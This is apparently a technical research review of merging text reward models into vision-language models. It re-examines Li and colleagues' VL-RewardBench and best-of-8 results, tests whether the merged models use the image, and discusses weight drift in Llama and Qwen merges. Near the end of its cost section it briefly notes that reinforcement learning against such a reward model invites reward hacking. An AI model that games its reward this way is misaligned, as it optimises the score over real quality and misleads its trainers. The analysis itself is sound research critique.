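| Tulu-3-RM | DARE with task arithmetic | 63.4 | 68.9 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| Tulu-3-RM | DARE with TIES | 63.9 | 65.6 | 57.2 | 63.2 | 62.2 |

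All the parents score below 50% overall, as one would expect on a benchmark that includes pairs selected because four small VLMs misjudged them. On the reasoning pairs, which were not filtered this way, every parent scores a little above 50%.

The best merge with Tulu-2.5-RM is DARE with task arithmetic, at 59.7%, and the best with Tulu-3-RM is TIES, at 66.0%. The standard error on 1,250 pairs is about 1.4 points, so the eight merges that don't use weighted averaging score between four and eleven standard errors above chance. The two weighted averages (51.0% and 51.5%) did only as well as a judge whose errors are unrelated to those of the four small VLMs.

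Nearly all of the gain comes from hallucination pairs. The best Tulu-2.5-RM merge gets a net 260 more pairs right than Tulu-2.5-RM alone, and 227 of those are hallucination pairs. The best Tulu-3-RM merge gains 281 hallucination pairs and 25 general pairs but loses 18 reasoning pairs. Most of the errors are simple ones. According to the VL-RewardBench paper by Li and colleagues, 531 of the 895 errors that annotators tagged were about whether an object was in the image.

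Part of the merged models' lead over their VLM parent may come from scoring each answer separately, whereas the parent compares two answers in one prompt. The VL-RewardBench paper tested two versions of LLaVA-Critic, a VLM trained to judge answers. On hallucination pairs, the version that scored answers separately did 9.1 points better than the version that compared them, a difference that did not involve merging. Separate scoring can't explain the lead over the text reward models, because they also score answers one at a time.

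Li and colleagues stress that their merges beat Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, a much larger model from the same family as the VLM parent, which scores 56.2% overall. The Tulu-2.5-RM merges lead it by at most 3.5 points, less than two standard errors of the difference, and one merge ties while another falls behind. The four better Tulu-3-RM merges lead by 7 to 10 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

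They also conclude that the more advanced recipes beat the simpler ones. The advanced recipes do beat weighted averaging, but the comparison isn't clean because averaging also treated the embeddings differently. The conclusion does not hold for task arithmetic, which is nearly as simple as averaging and scores within about two points of the best advanced recipe for each reward model.

### Picking the best of eight answers

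The next table shows how often the chosen answer was correct. Random choice gets 48.2% on TextVQA, 29.2% on the standard half of MMMU-Pro and 18.4% on the vision half. The VLM parent gets 46.4%, 28.8% and 19.8%.

| Selector | TextVQA, Tulu-2.5 | TextVQA, Tulu-3 | Standard, Tulu-2.5 | Standard, Tulu-3 | Vision, Tulu-2.5 | Vision, Tulu-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 42.6 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 21.4 | 20.4 |
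| Caption-then-score | 43.2 | 38.3 | 30.9 | 31.3 | 23.4 | 23.7 |
| Weighted averaging | 54.7 | 45.8 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 22.1 | 19.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 59.0 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 31.6 | 22.7 | 20.9 |
| TIES | 64.2 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 22.6 | 20.6 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 58.8 | 36.1 | 30.3 | 30.2 | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| DARE with TIES | 57.3 | 56.9 | 31.6 | 31.4 | 22.0 | 21.8 |

Li and colleagues write that merged models beat both parents across nearly all methods and benchmarks. All ten merged models beat both parents on VL-RewardBench overall. In best-of-8 selection, six of the ten do so on TextVQA, seven on the standard half of MMMU-Pro, and nine on the vision half.

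The VLM parent is a weak baseline here. It gives each answer one of only five grades, so some of the eight answers must tie, and its accuracy is close to chance on all three tests.

#### TextVQA

With Tulu-2.5-RM, every merge beats random choice, TIES by 16 points. With Tulu-3-RM, four of the five merges do worse than random choice. TIES, the best merge of all on VL-RewardBench, gets 28.3% on TextVQA, about 20 points lower than choosing among the VLM's answers at random.

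A reward model can score that far below a random draw without systematically preferring wrong answers. The eight candidates often repeat the same short answer, which helps a random draw because the VLM's most frequent answer is often correct. A reward model gives identical answers identical scores, so its choice doesn't depend on how often each one appears. Suppose five of the eight candidates correctly say "Nokia" and the other three each give a different wrong name. A random draw is right 62.5% of the time, while a reward model whose scores were unrelated to correctness would be right 25% of the time. Tulu-3-RM's 27.4% may therefore reflect a lack of information about the image more than a preference for wrong answers, and the TIES merge did almost nothing to fix that.

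By the same argument, choosing the most common answer should be a harder baseline to beat. It needs no reward model, but Li and colleagues do not report it. Even the 64.2% is therefore hard to judge, since a simple vote might do as well.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor TextVQA results to Tulu-3-RM's weakness on that task, but DARE with TIES, which also has Tulu-3-RM as a parent, reaches 56.9%, 28.6 points more than TIES alone. The two recipes differ mainly in how they thin the task vectors, with DARE doing it at random and TIES by size. Such a large gap between similar merges suggests that small details of the merge decide whether the model can do this task. Because DARE's deletions are random and the paper gives one result per recipe, a second draw could give a quite different result.

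#### MMMU-Pro

Merging helps little on MMMU-Pro. The best merges score 2.4 points above random choice on the standard half and 4.3 points above it on the vision half. The test has roughly 1,600 questions (the VL-RewardBench paper counts 1,568 with a single image), so the standard error is about one point, and these gains are the best of ten merges. Caption-then-score matches the merges on the standard half and beats all ten on the vision half. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' statement that merging matches or surpasses this baseline.

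A judge can choose better answers on this kind of question. In the VL-RewardBench paper, GPT-4o raised the MMMU-Pro accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another small VLM, from 35.7% to 52.5% by choosing among eight of its answers to each question.

The ten merged models do not show the close correlation that this paper found between benchmark accuracy and best-of-8 gains. Their overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlates at about 0.69 with their accuracy on the standard half of MMMU-Pro, roughly zero with the vision half, and −0.57 with TextVQA. Much of the negative correlation comes from the difference between the two reward models, since merges with Tulu-3-RM do better on VL-RewardBench and worse on TextVQA. Even so, a developer who chose a merge by its VL-RewardBench score would tend to get one that does worse on TextVQA.

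### Does the merged model use the image?

A merged model could improve without using the image, because the merge changed how its backbone judges text. To check, Li and colleagues ran all ten merged models again without the image. The adapter then passes nothing on, so the reward head scores the question and answer from the merged text backbone alone. The table shows how many points the image added.

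| Merge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro standard | MMMU-Pro vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tulu-2.5-RM** | | | | | | |
| Weighted averaging | −2.2 | +20.8 | −4.1 | +8.9 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Task arithmetic | +4.3 | +20.4 | +0.6 | +20.3 | −0.8 | +1.7 |
| TIES | −1.1 | +23.0 | −0.6 | +23.3 | −2.1 | +1.6 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | +4.4 | +23.4 | +2.2 | +22.6 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
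| DARE with TIES | +3.3 | +19.2 | −0.6 | +20.4 | −0.5 | +1.2 |
| **Tulu-3-RM** | | | | | | |
| Weighted averaging | −1.1 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +25.5 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Task arithmetic | +3.8 | +19.3 | +4.4 | +1.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| TIES | −0.6 | +33.5 | −3.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | +3.8 | +18.4 | +2.2 | −5.8 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| DARE with TIES | +8.7 | +20.9 | +1.9 | +29.2 | +0.6 | +1.4 |

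In nine of the ten merges, including the image adds 18 to 34 points on hallucination pairs. This gain is the strongest evidence that merging works as its inventors hoped, because both text reward models learned their preferences from text alone and merging added no training. The gain also fits the conjecture that the text layers treat a conflict between answer and image somewhat like a conflict between answer and question.

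The image adds little to accuracy in the general and reasoning categories. The changes run from −4.1 to +8.7 points, and the categories have only 183 and 318 pairs, so most of the changes could be chance. The reasoning result is disappointing because many of those pairs come from the parts of MathVerse, a mathematics test, that depend most on the diagram. The merged models seem to judge worked solutions mainly from their text.

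Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the standard half of MMMU-Pro, where the image lowered accuracy in eight of ten merges. They suggest that those questions depend more on coherent text than on vision. The vision half is harder to explain that way, because its questions appear only inside the images, and a model without the image has to score solutions without the question. The merged models still reached 20.2% to 21.6% accuracy without the image, above random choice, presumably by preferring coherent solutions. Adding the image, and with it the question, raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

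The tasks on which the image helps also depend on the merging method. With weighted averaging and Tulu-3-RM, the image adds 25.5 points on TextVQA and 1.1 on hallucination pairs. With TIES and the same reward model, it adds nothing on TextVQA and 33.5 points on hallucination pairs. The image affects the scores of both merged models, but neither gains much from it on both tasks.

Some of the improvement on VL-RewardBench needs no image at all. The table below splits the overall gain of four merges into two steps.

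| Merge | Reward model alone | Merged, no image | Merged, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2.5-RM, DARE with task arithmetic | 38.9 | 44.5 | 59.7 |
| Tulu-3-RM, weighted averaging | 43.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| Tulu-3-RM, task arithmetic | 43.0 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Tulu-3-RM, TIES | 43.0 | 46.8 | 66.0 |

The first step moves the models towards 50%, as expected if merging disrupts some of the learned biases that put the text reward model below chance. General pairs are an exception. On these, Tulu-3-RM alone scores 45.4%, while its task-arithmetic merge scores 59.6% without the image and 63.4% with it. Most of that gain came from combining two text backbones. Perhaps the VLM's language model learned something about everyday requests from instruction tuning that the reward model lacked.

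Removing the image is also a fairly blunt test, because any image might shift every hidden state in the same general way, and that shift could weaken a bias in the text reward model. Running the models with the wrong image would separate this effect from real use of the image's content, but Li and colleagues did not do so. Two facts make it more likely that the models do use the content. The VL-RewardBench paper found no systematic difference in length between better and worse answers, so a changed preference for long answers would not raise accuracy. On TextVQA, the right word usually has to come from the image, and four of the five Tulu-2.5-RM merges gain over 20 points from having the image.

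### One pair, scored six ways

One example in the paper gives an unusually clean comparison because the two answers share most of their text. The task is to describe in detail a photograph of children playing soccer. Both answers begin with the same sentences about the children, the spectators and some chairs. The better answer then mentions backpacks, a handbag, a few cars and an umbrella, while the worse one adds goalposts that "stand tall, ready for the players to score" and a remark about the charm of the grass. The second answer is presumably labelled worse because the photograph shows no goalposts.

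The last column turns the gap between the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Model | Better answer | Worse answer | Gap | Probability for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2.5-RM | 2.172 | 2.279 | −0.107 | 0.47 |
| Weighted averaging | 1.896 | 1.602 | +0.294 | 0.57 |
| Task arithmetic | 3.504 | 1.824 | +1.680 | 0.84 |
| TIES | 2.678 | 1.964 | +0.714 | 0.67 |
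| DARE with task arithmetic | 3.518 | 1.691 | +1.826 | 0.86 |
| DARE with TIES | 3.443 | 1.654 | +1.789 | 0.86 |

The text reward model scores the two answers almost equally, which is reasonable because goalposts and parked cars are equally plausible at a soccer match. All five merged models score the right answer higher, weighted averaging by a narrow margin and the others by wider ones. Li and colleagues report the same pattern in most of their examples.

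Only the gap between the scores within a row is meaningful, so the rise in the better answer's score under task arithmetic, from 2.172 to 3.504, means little by itself. A second example shows this. Asked how many bananas a photograph shows, one answer gives at least 26 and the other gives 47. Tulu-3-RM scored them 1.40 and 2.34, while its TIES merge scored them 7.99 and 7.55. Both scores rose by more than five points, but the merge preferred the first answer because the gap changed from −0.93 to +0.44.

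The banana pair is also less convincing evidence that the merged models use the image. A model could prefer "at least 26" to "47" without counting anything, because the first is more cautious. Scores for the pair without the image would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't give these for individual pairs. Li and colleagues also chose all four of their published examples from cases where the text reward model was wrong and every merge was right.

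### How far the tuning affects the results

Li and colleagues tuned on 400 RLAIF-V pairs, which barely distinguished one setting from another. For task arithmetic with Tulu-2.5-RM, $\lambda = 0$ tied with $\lambda = 1$.

The published conference version of the paper by Li and colleagues includes the ancestor's weights in the task-arithmetic formula, which confirms that leaving them out of the earlier version was a mistake. If the tie between the plain ancestor ($\lambda = 0$) and the full merge were real, the preference-trained layers would contribute nothing on these pairs. With Tulu-3-RM, however, the plain ancestor scored 49.3% and full-strength task arithmetic scored 55.3%. Two comparisons on 400 pairs are too few to tell whether those layers help.

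The search results still suggest that full-strength changes ($\lambda = 1$) help. Averaged over the two DARE recipes, which share the same grid, and over both reward models and all four densities, validation accuracy is 51.5% at $\lambda = 0.5$, 53.2% at $\lambda = 0.7$ and 55.8% at $\lambda = 1$. At matching density, $\lambda = 1$ beat $\lambda = 0.5$ in all sixteen comparisons, though these are far from independent because they all use the same 400 pairs.

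The noisy search makes the reported models close to arbitrary picks from the grid. A better validation set might have found stronger ones, although Li and colleagues found that $\lambda$ made little difference to DARE with task arithmetic on VL-RewardBench. The noise does not inflate the test scores, because they chose their settings on other data. Overlap between the validation set and VL-RewardBench is a minor worry. RLAIF-V has about 83,000 pairs and is one of several sources for the benchmark's 749 hallucination pairs, so a random sample of 400 would include no more than about four of them.

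The claim that merged models beat their parents on VL-RewardBench holds up despite the weak tuning. The ranking of the elaborate recipes does not, since they differ by only a few points and each depends on a nearly arbitrary choice of settings. The weak tuning is a bigger problem for the practical claim that a developer can build a useful reward model this way. DARE with task arithmetic and Tulu-3-RM has the highest validation score, 58.0%, so a developer who followed the procedure would choose it. That model gets 65.4% on VL-RewardBench but 36.1% on TextVQA, 12 points below random choice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings differ between benchmarks.

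In validation, the ten selected models scored between 52.0% and 58.0% on ordinary RLAIF-V pairs. The same models scored between 51.0% and 74.1% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, which partly come from the same collection and are supposed to be much harder. The TIES merge with Tulu-3-RM scored 54.3% on the ordinary pairs and 74.1% on the hard ones. The paper does not discuss why a model would do better on the supposedly harder pairs.

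Bad labels might account for some of this. In RLAIF-V, an open-source VLM checks each claim in an answer, and the pair's label comes from comparing the answers' combined scores. Many pairs could be near ties. People checked the VL-RewardBench pairs and threw out the wrong and ambiguous ones. But Gemini models exceed 95% on randomly drawn pairs in the VL-RewardBench paper's own check, which would be impossible if the labels in the source collections were mostly unreliable. (That check mixed several collections, so the RLAIF-V labels could still be worse than the rest.)

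The way the test pairs were selected may also explain the result. A judge that tends to make the opposite errors from the four small VLMs would score higher on pairs those models misjudged than on ordinary pairs. If text preference training gave the merged models different preferences from a typical small VLM, the filter would raise their scores. It would also tilt the comparison with larger VLMs in their favor, since larger VLMs may share more of the small models' errors. Scoring the merged models on ordinary pairs with human-checked labels would show which explanation is right. Until someone does that, the 66% score describes performance on a deliberately unusual test, and 55% is the better guess for how often these models agree with the labels on ordinary image preference data.

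### Cost and what remains untested

Merging takes little computing power. Li and colleagues did all of it on ordinary server processors with 128 GB of memory. Eleven weighted averages took about an hour and a half, twelve DARE merges about three hours and twelve TIES merges about six. Scoring the validation pairs took roughly an hour and a half per recipe on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gaming. A lab without a training cluster could repeat the whole study in a few days.

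Li and colleagues note that their study covers only one 11-billion-parameter VLM and two 8-billion-parameter reward models, all from the Llama family. They also note that a merged model inherits its parents' biases.

They did not use a merged model for reinforcement learning, citing the method's sensitivity to its settings and their limited computing power. This leaves the main use of a reward model untested. In best-of-8 selection, the reward model only chooses among answers the VLM has written, so its errors can do only limited harm. Reinforcement learning leaves much more room for reward hacking, because the VLM itself changes to raise the score. Even choosing the highest-scoring of just eight answers pushed TextVQA accuracy far below chance for some merges. Still, a merged model that reliably penalized invented objects could be useful in training a VLM to describe images, even if it couldn't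 judge mathematics.

As of autumn 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication, although the code and data are public. It also seems that no one has merged a text reward model into a VLM built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

The closest later work on a Qwen backbone merges something different. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) concerns reward models that score a generated image against the prompt that asked for it. The researchers attached a linear reward head to a small Qwen3 VLM and trained it on ImageRewardDB, a set of human preferences about generated images. They trained only the head for one epoch, then trained the last nine layers of the language model along with it for three more. They then interpolated between the original backbone and the trained one, keeping the trained head:

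$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{ft}}$$

Here $\phi_{\text{base}}$ is the VLM's original backbone and $\phi_{\text{ft}}$ is the same backbone after reward training. Training the head first was meant to keep the two close enough to average, and *WARM* took the same precaution. Both sets of weights belong to the same VLM, and the preferences came from images, so this merge does not test whether text preferences carry over to images.

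Other researchers working on Qwen have skipped merging. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, for example, trains a label-free reward head on a frozen Qwen3-VL. Li and colleagues trained two such heads on separate halves of the same data. The heads tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. Reward models with the same overall score can behave quite differently, so a replication of the merging experiments would need to report each category and each best-of-8 task separately.

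## Why does merging fail when the two backbones have drifted apart?

Adding or averaging two models' weights makes sense only if a given weight has the same function in both models. This holds at first for two models with a common ancestor. Further training moves each backbone away from that ancestor, and merging two backbones that are far apart can produce a model that works worse than either of them.

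Nobody seems to have measured the drift between a VLM and a text reward model. Existing drift measurements come from researchers who merged text models specialized in reasoning or instruction following into VLMs, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

### Why the parents need a common ancestor

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, a set of units that read the hidden state, compute one number each and write the results back:

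$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\,\phi(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ determines what unit $i$ reads, row $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ determines what it writes, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. The order of the units is arbitrary. If a matrix $P$ reorders the rows, then

$$(P\,W_{\text{down}})^{\top}\phi(P\,W_{\text{up}}\,x) = W_{\text{down}}^{\top}P^{\top}P\,\phi(W_{\text{up}}\,x) = W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\phi(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

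because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. A layer with 1,000 units can therefore have its units in 1,000! different orders, a number with more than 2,500 digits, and compute exactly the same thing in all of them.

Two models that start from different random weights will almost certainly end up with their hidden units in different orders. Suppose that $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero and that two models both compute $\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)$ with two hidden units. In model A, unit 1 takes $x_1$ as input and has output weight +1, while unit 2 takes $x_2$ and has output weight −1. Model B has the same two units in the opposite order. If we average the two models' weights, both units take $(x_1+x_2)/2$ as input and have output weight 0, so the merged model always outputs zero.

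Fine-tuning two models from the same ancestor avoids mismatched units, because both inherit the order of its units and small weight changes rarely turn one unit into another. The ancestor also fixes what each position in the hidden state means. A merged reward model needs this because the copied adapter and the copied reward head can work together only if they use the same coordinates.

Even with a shared order, merging can fail. Nobody has trained the merged weights, so some models between the parents must also work well. In *Bring Reason to Vision*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state the usual assumption that models fine-tuned from the same starting weights lie in a connected region of weight space. *Model soups* supported this for image classifiers trained on the same task. A VLM and a text reward model have learned different tasks from different kinds of input, so the assumption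 is less safe for them.

### What drift does to a merge

Suppose that training has brought the VLM close to a minimum of its loss. Moving its weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$ then raises the loss by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *FRISM*, use this approximation to analyse how merging damages a VLM's vision. Weighted averaging moves the VLM's backbone by $(1-\lambda)(\theta^R-\theta^V)$, so the damage is about

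$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)^2\,(\theta^R-\theta^V)^{\top} H\,(\theta^R-\theta^V)$$

Doubling the distance between the parents quadruples the damage, and so does doubling the text model's share.

The distance between two backbones doesn't fully predict whether they will merge well, because the direction of the difference matters as much as its length. Backbones that are far apart can still merge well if the loss is flat along the direction between them, but even a short move can be harmful if the loss curves sharply. The approximation also holds only for small moves, and beyond some point the loss can rise much faster than it predicts.

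### Llama 3.2 Vision as an easy case

All the successful reward merges used one VLM, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The explanation of why the old reward head still works assumes that Meta froze the language layers while it trained the image adapter, and that image training therefore never changed them. Comparing the public weights of the VLM's text layers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would test this directly, since any difference would show that some of the later training had changed the text layers.

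When the backbone's layers are frozen, the two parents differ only in their text training. The adapter learned to work with a fixed backbone, which the merge then changes by a modest amount.

Many other VLMs are trained differently. *DRIFT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe as training the image encoder and the language backbone together. Part of the model's ability to use images then depends on changes to the backbone's weights. A merge that shrinks those changes or adds conflicting ones can damage vision, even though it leaves the encoder and the adapter untouched. The Llama result is therefore weak evidence about VLMs in general.

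### What happened with other VLMs

Chen, Zhang and their co-authors used weighted averaging to merge VLMs with text models trained for mathematics. They tried VLM weights of $\lambda$ = 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, and chose 0.9 for LLaVA-Next-8B, a VLM built on Llama 3, so the mathematics model had a weight of only 0.1. Because 0.9 was the largest value they tried, an even smaller contribution from the mathematics model might have done better.

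Chen and colleagues' best merge raised LLaVA-Next's accuracy on the mathematical questions in MathVista, a test of problems with pictures, from 25.4% to 28.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the test's general questions about images from 51.7% to 48.7%. Most of the text models did not help Idefics2, a VLM built on Mistral's language model, which they attribute to the mathematics training Idefics2 had already received. InternVL2-76B, a much larger VLM, gained about one point.

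The gains for LLaVA-Next grew almost in proportion to the length of its answers. Merging led the model to write longer step-by-step solutions, especially in geometry. A reward model that outputs a single score can't benefit from writing longer solutions, so even a successful reasoning merge is weak evidence that merging would help a reward model judge solutions better.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to Qwen. The table shows accuracy before and after merging. MathVision is a set of competition problems, and the MathVerse column uses the version of MathVerse in which the question appears only inside the image.

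| VLM | Text model | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-8B | Dart-Uniform | 37.4 → 38.2 | 13.8 → 15.8 | 16.0 → 17.4 |
| Idefics-8B | MetaMath | 51.8 → 53.2 | 17.1 → 11.8 | 11.0 → 12.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-Math-7B | 61.2 → 60.2 | 21.1 → 21.7 | 26.9 → 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.9 → 65.8 | 25.0 → 22.7 | 41.4 → 33.2 |

Merging helped LLaVA-Next slightly on all three tests. Idefics gained on two and lost 5.3 points on the third. Qwen2-VL barely changed, and Qwen2.5-VL lost accuracy on all three, most of all on MathVerse. More elaborate merging methods also made Qwen2.5-VL worse. Its average over six scores fell from 44.7 to between 40.3 and 42.8 with task arithmetic, TIES, two versions of DARE, and a method that swaps whole layers.

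The families where merging worked had an advantage unrelated to drift, because their merging weights had been tuned. Chen and colleagues tuned the weights for LLaVA-Next and Idefics on MathVista, and the table's figures for these models match theirs to the decimal, so the figures probably come from that earlier paper. For Qwen2.5-VL, Huang, Zhang and their co-authors reused the earlier paper's settings without tuning them.

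#### Measuring the distance

To explain the pattern, Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared the backbones of each pair layer by layer. They computed the L2 distance, which is the length of the difference between corresponding weights, and the cosine similarity, which measures whether two sets of weights point in the same direction. They report the results only as plots and verbal descriptions. The backbones in the Llama and Mistral pairs are relatively close, while those in the Qwen pairs are much further apart and differ sharply in the size of their weights. The researchers conclude that this distance likely explains why merging fails for Qwen.

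The measurements support that explanation only loosely. Raw distances depend on the size of a family's weights, so a fair comparison between Llama and Qwen would divide each distance by the length of the ancestor's weights. Cosine similarity between whole backbones mostly reflects their shared ancestor. If each parent had moved away from the ancestor by 5% of the ancestor's length, in unrelated directions, the cosine would still be 0.9975. The cosine between the two task vectors would show more clearly whether the changes conflict. Qwen2-VL is also a problem for the explanation, because merging changed its scores by a point or less even though, by this account, its backbone is far from Qwen2-Math's.

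#### The ancestry of the text model

The worst result may be due more to the text model than to the VLM. According to an appendix to *DRIFT*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained from Qwen-Math-7B, a mathematics model, rather than from the general Qwen2.5 language model. Huang, Ye and colleagues describe both the VLM and this text model as descendants of Qwen2.5, so the two probably still have a common ancestor. But the text model has since had two rounds of specialized training, first in mathematics and then in long reasoning. The other three text models in the table specialize only in mathematics, so the experiment changes both the VLM and the type of text model.

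*FRISM* helps to separate the two because it merges different text models into the same VLM. It combines Qwen2.5-VL-7B with either DeepSeek's model or OpenThinker3-7B, another reasoning model, using task arithmetic at several strengths. The table gives the average over six reasoning tests and over three perception tests, which check abilities such as reading text in photographs.

| Text model's coefficient | DeepSeek, reasoning | DeepSeek, perception | OpenThinker3, reasoning | OpenThinker3, perception |
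|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no merge) | 47.4 | 82.9 | 47.4 | 82.9 |
| 0.10 | 46.4 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 82.8 |
| 0.15 | 26.9 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 82.3 |
| 0.20 | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 | 81.5 |

(The formula in the appendix applies the coefficient to both task vectors. A VLM with only a tenth of its own training would hardly score 46.4, so the coefficient presumably applies to the text model's change alone.)

With DeepSeek's model, merging lowers the reasoning average by 1.0 point at a setting of 0.10 and by 20.5 points at 0.15. Under the quadratic approximation, the increase in loss at 0.15 would be only 2.25 times the increase at 0.10. Accuracy is a different measure from loss, but a jump this large suggests that the merged model had left the region where the approximation holds. The average for ThinkLite-VL-7B, a VLM with extra training in reasoning, also drops sharply between these settings, from 49.7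 before merging to 49.0 at 0.10 and 28.6 at 0.15.

Merging OpenThinker3 into the same VLM causes only a slow decline. So whether the merge collapses depends on the text model, and *DRIFT*'s result for Qwen2.5-VL doesn't show that the VLM resists merging. OpenThinker3 may be closer to the VLM or may differ from it in more harmless directions, and telling which would require measuring both distances. At a larger scale, merging the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same family, raised the reasoning average from 57.3 to 58.7.

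Careful settings can also avoid the damage but bring little benefit. In *FRISM*'s experiments, the DeepSeek merge scored 47.8 using DARE with a coefficient of 0.1, against 47.4 for the unmerged VLM. For this pair, stronger merging starts to cause damage before the text model contributes a useful gain.

### Why a small dose would not rescue a reward merge

Merging a reasoning model into a VLM does less damage if the merged backbone stays close to the VLM. The vision encoder, adapter and output layer all come from the VLM, so a backbone that is 90% VLM still fits them.

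In a merged reward model, moving the backbone weights towards the VLM suits the adapter but shifts the hidden states away from those the copied reward head was trained on. Moving the weights towards the text reward model suits the head but not the adapter. A merged backbone can work with both parts if the two original backbones are close together, but if they are far apart, there may be no point between them that does.

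No experiment has tested this reasoning directly. It is consistent with the settings that worked for Llama, where four of the five recipes for Tulu-2.5-RM added at least half of the reward model's change and still gave useful results on VL-RewardBench. If merging worked only with a tenth of a text model's change, as it did for Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek's model, the merged reward model would keep very little of the preference training, but its reward head would have been trained on hidden states that reflect all of it. Training a new head on the merged backbone could fix this mismatch, but it would need labelled examples and would not restore the missing preference training.

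A reward model may be more tolerant in another respect. A VLM solving a problem writes hundreds of words, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. A reward model processes the finished answer once and outputs one number, so small errors have less chance to build up. It is still unclear which effect is stronger.

### Does a preference transfer like instruction following or like mathematics?

Some skills survive a merge much better than others. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of nine methods, instruction following improved by an average of 28.1 points, and the ability to answer in Chinese or Japanese by 3.4 points. The average gain on the mathematical part of MathVista was about one point, and more than half of the merges lowered accuracy on MathVerse.

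Merging also improved instruction following in Qwen VLMs. Merging Qwen2-VL-7B with Qwen2-7B-Instruct by task arithmetic raised the VLM's score from 33.0 to 76.1 on MIA-Bench, a test of detailed instructions about images, and from 16.1 to 50.1 on WildVision, which collects open-ended user requests. A merging method that needs no tuning raised the MIA-Bench score of the 72-billion-parameter version from 55.5 to 91.5. Xu and colleagues found only small gains in mathematics, between 0.5 and 2.5 points, at every size they tested. Qwen backbones can evidently benefit from a text model's training when the two parents are suitable.

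The instruction-following gains are large partly because Xu and colleagues used base versions of Qwen2-VL and Idefics2, which their developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. Scores therefore started very low, at 9.8 on MIA-Bench for Idefics2. Still, merging did more than make up for the missing training, since the merged Idefics2 scored above 70 and the developers' own instruction-tuned version scored 56.4.

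Xu and colleagues suggest that, for mathematics, merging transfers the text model's reasoning but also weakens vision. A merged 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL solved a triangle problem that the original got wrong, but failed to identify the curve with the smallest area beneath it in a chart, which the original got right. On the MathVista questions that depend more on perception, every merged 7-billion-parameter model in their breakdown scored below the unmerged VLM.

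Judging answers draws on both instruction following and mathematics. A preference for direct, complete and polite answers resembles instruction following because it applies to any question, with or without an image, and because text preference training and instruction tuning use similar data. The Llama merges fit this comparison, since much of Tulu-3-RM's improvement on general pairs appeared even without the image. Judging a worked solution to a geometry problem is closer to mathematics, and the merged reward models gained little on reasoning pairs.

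Detecting an invented object depends on both models. The text reward model can supply a tendency to penalize contradictions, but only the VLM's vision can reveal them. The Llama merges improved most on this ability, which would also suffer most if a merge damaged vision. A reward merge into a VLM such as Qwen2.5-VL might therefore keep the preferences about style but lose the checks against the image. Such a merge would add little, since a text reward model already judges style reasonably well on its own. The analogy can't establish whether this would happen, but it gives a reason to report hallucination pairs separately in any attempt with a new VLM.

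### Using the weight difference to steer training

Several research groups have tried to keep the benefit of merging without switching to the mixed weights in one step. The experiments below all use VLMs that write answers, not reward models.

DRIFT, the method from Huang, Zhang and colleagues, trains the VLM on a small set of image problems and uses the text model only to bend the direction of training. It first computes the difference between the two backbones, $\Delta = \theta^{\text{text}} - \theta^V$. Ordinary training computes a gradient $g$ and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. DRIFT replaces $g$ with

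$$\tilde g = g + \alpha\,\frac{1+\cos(g,\Delta)}{2}\,\lVert g\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \alpha = -1$$

Because $\alpha$ is negative and training subtracts the gradient, the extra term pushes the weights towards the text model. Its strength depends on the direction of the ordinary step, which the training examples determine. If that step points straight at the text model, the cosine is −1 and the extra term disappears. If it points directly away, the cosine is +1 and the extra term cancels the step. Most of the time the two directions are probably close to perpendicular, as is usual with so many weights, and the extra term is then about half as strong as the gradient.

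The push also partly reverses the VLM's own training. $\Delta$ is the text model's task vector minus the VLM's, so moving along it removes some of what the VLM learned. The image examples have to correct for this at each step, which a one-shot merge cannot do.

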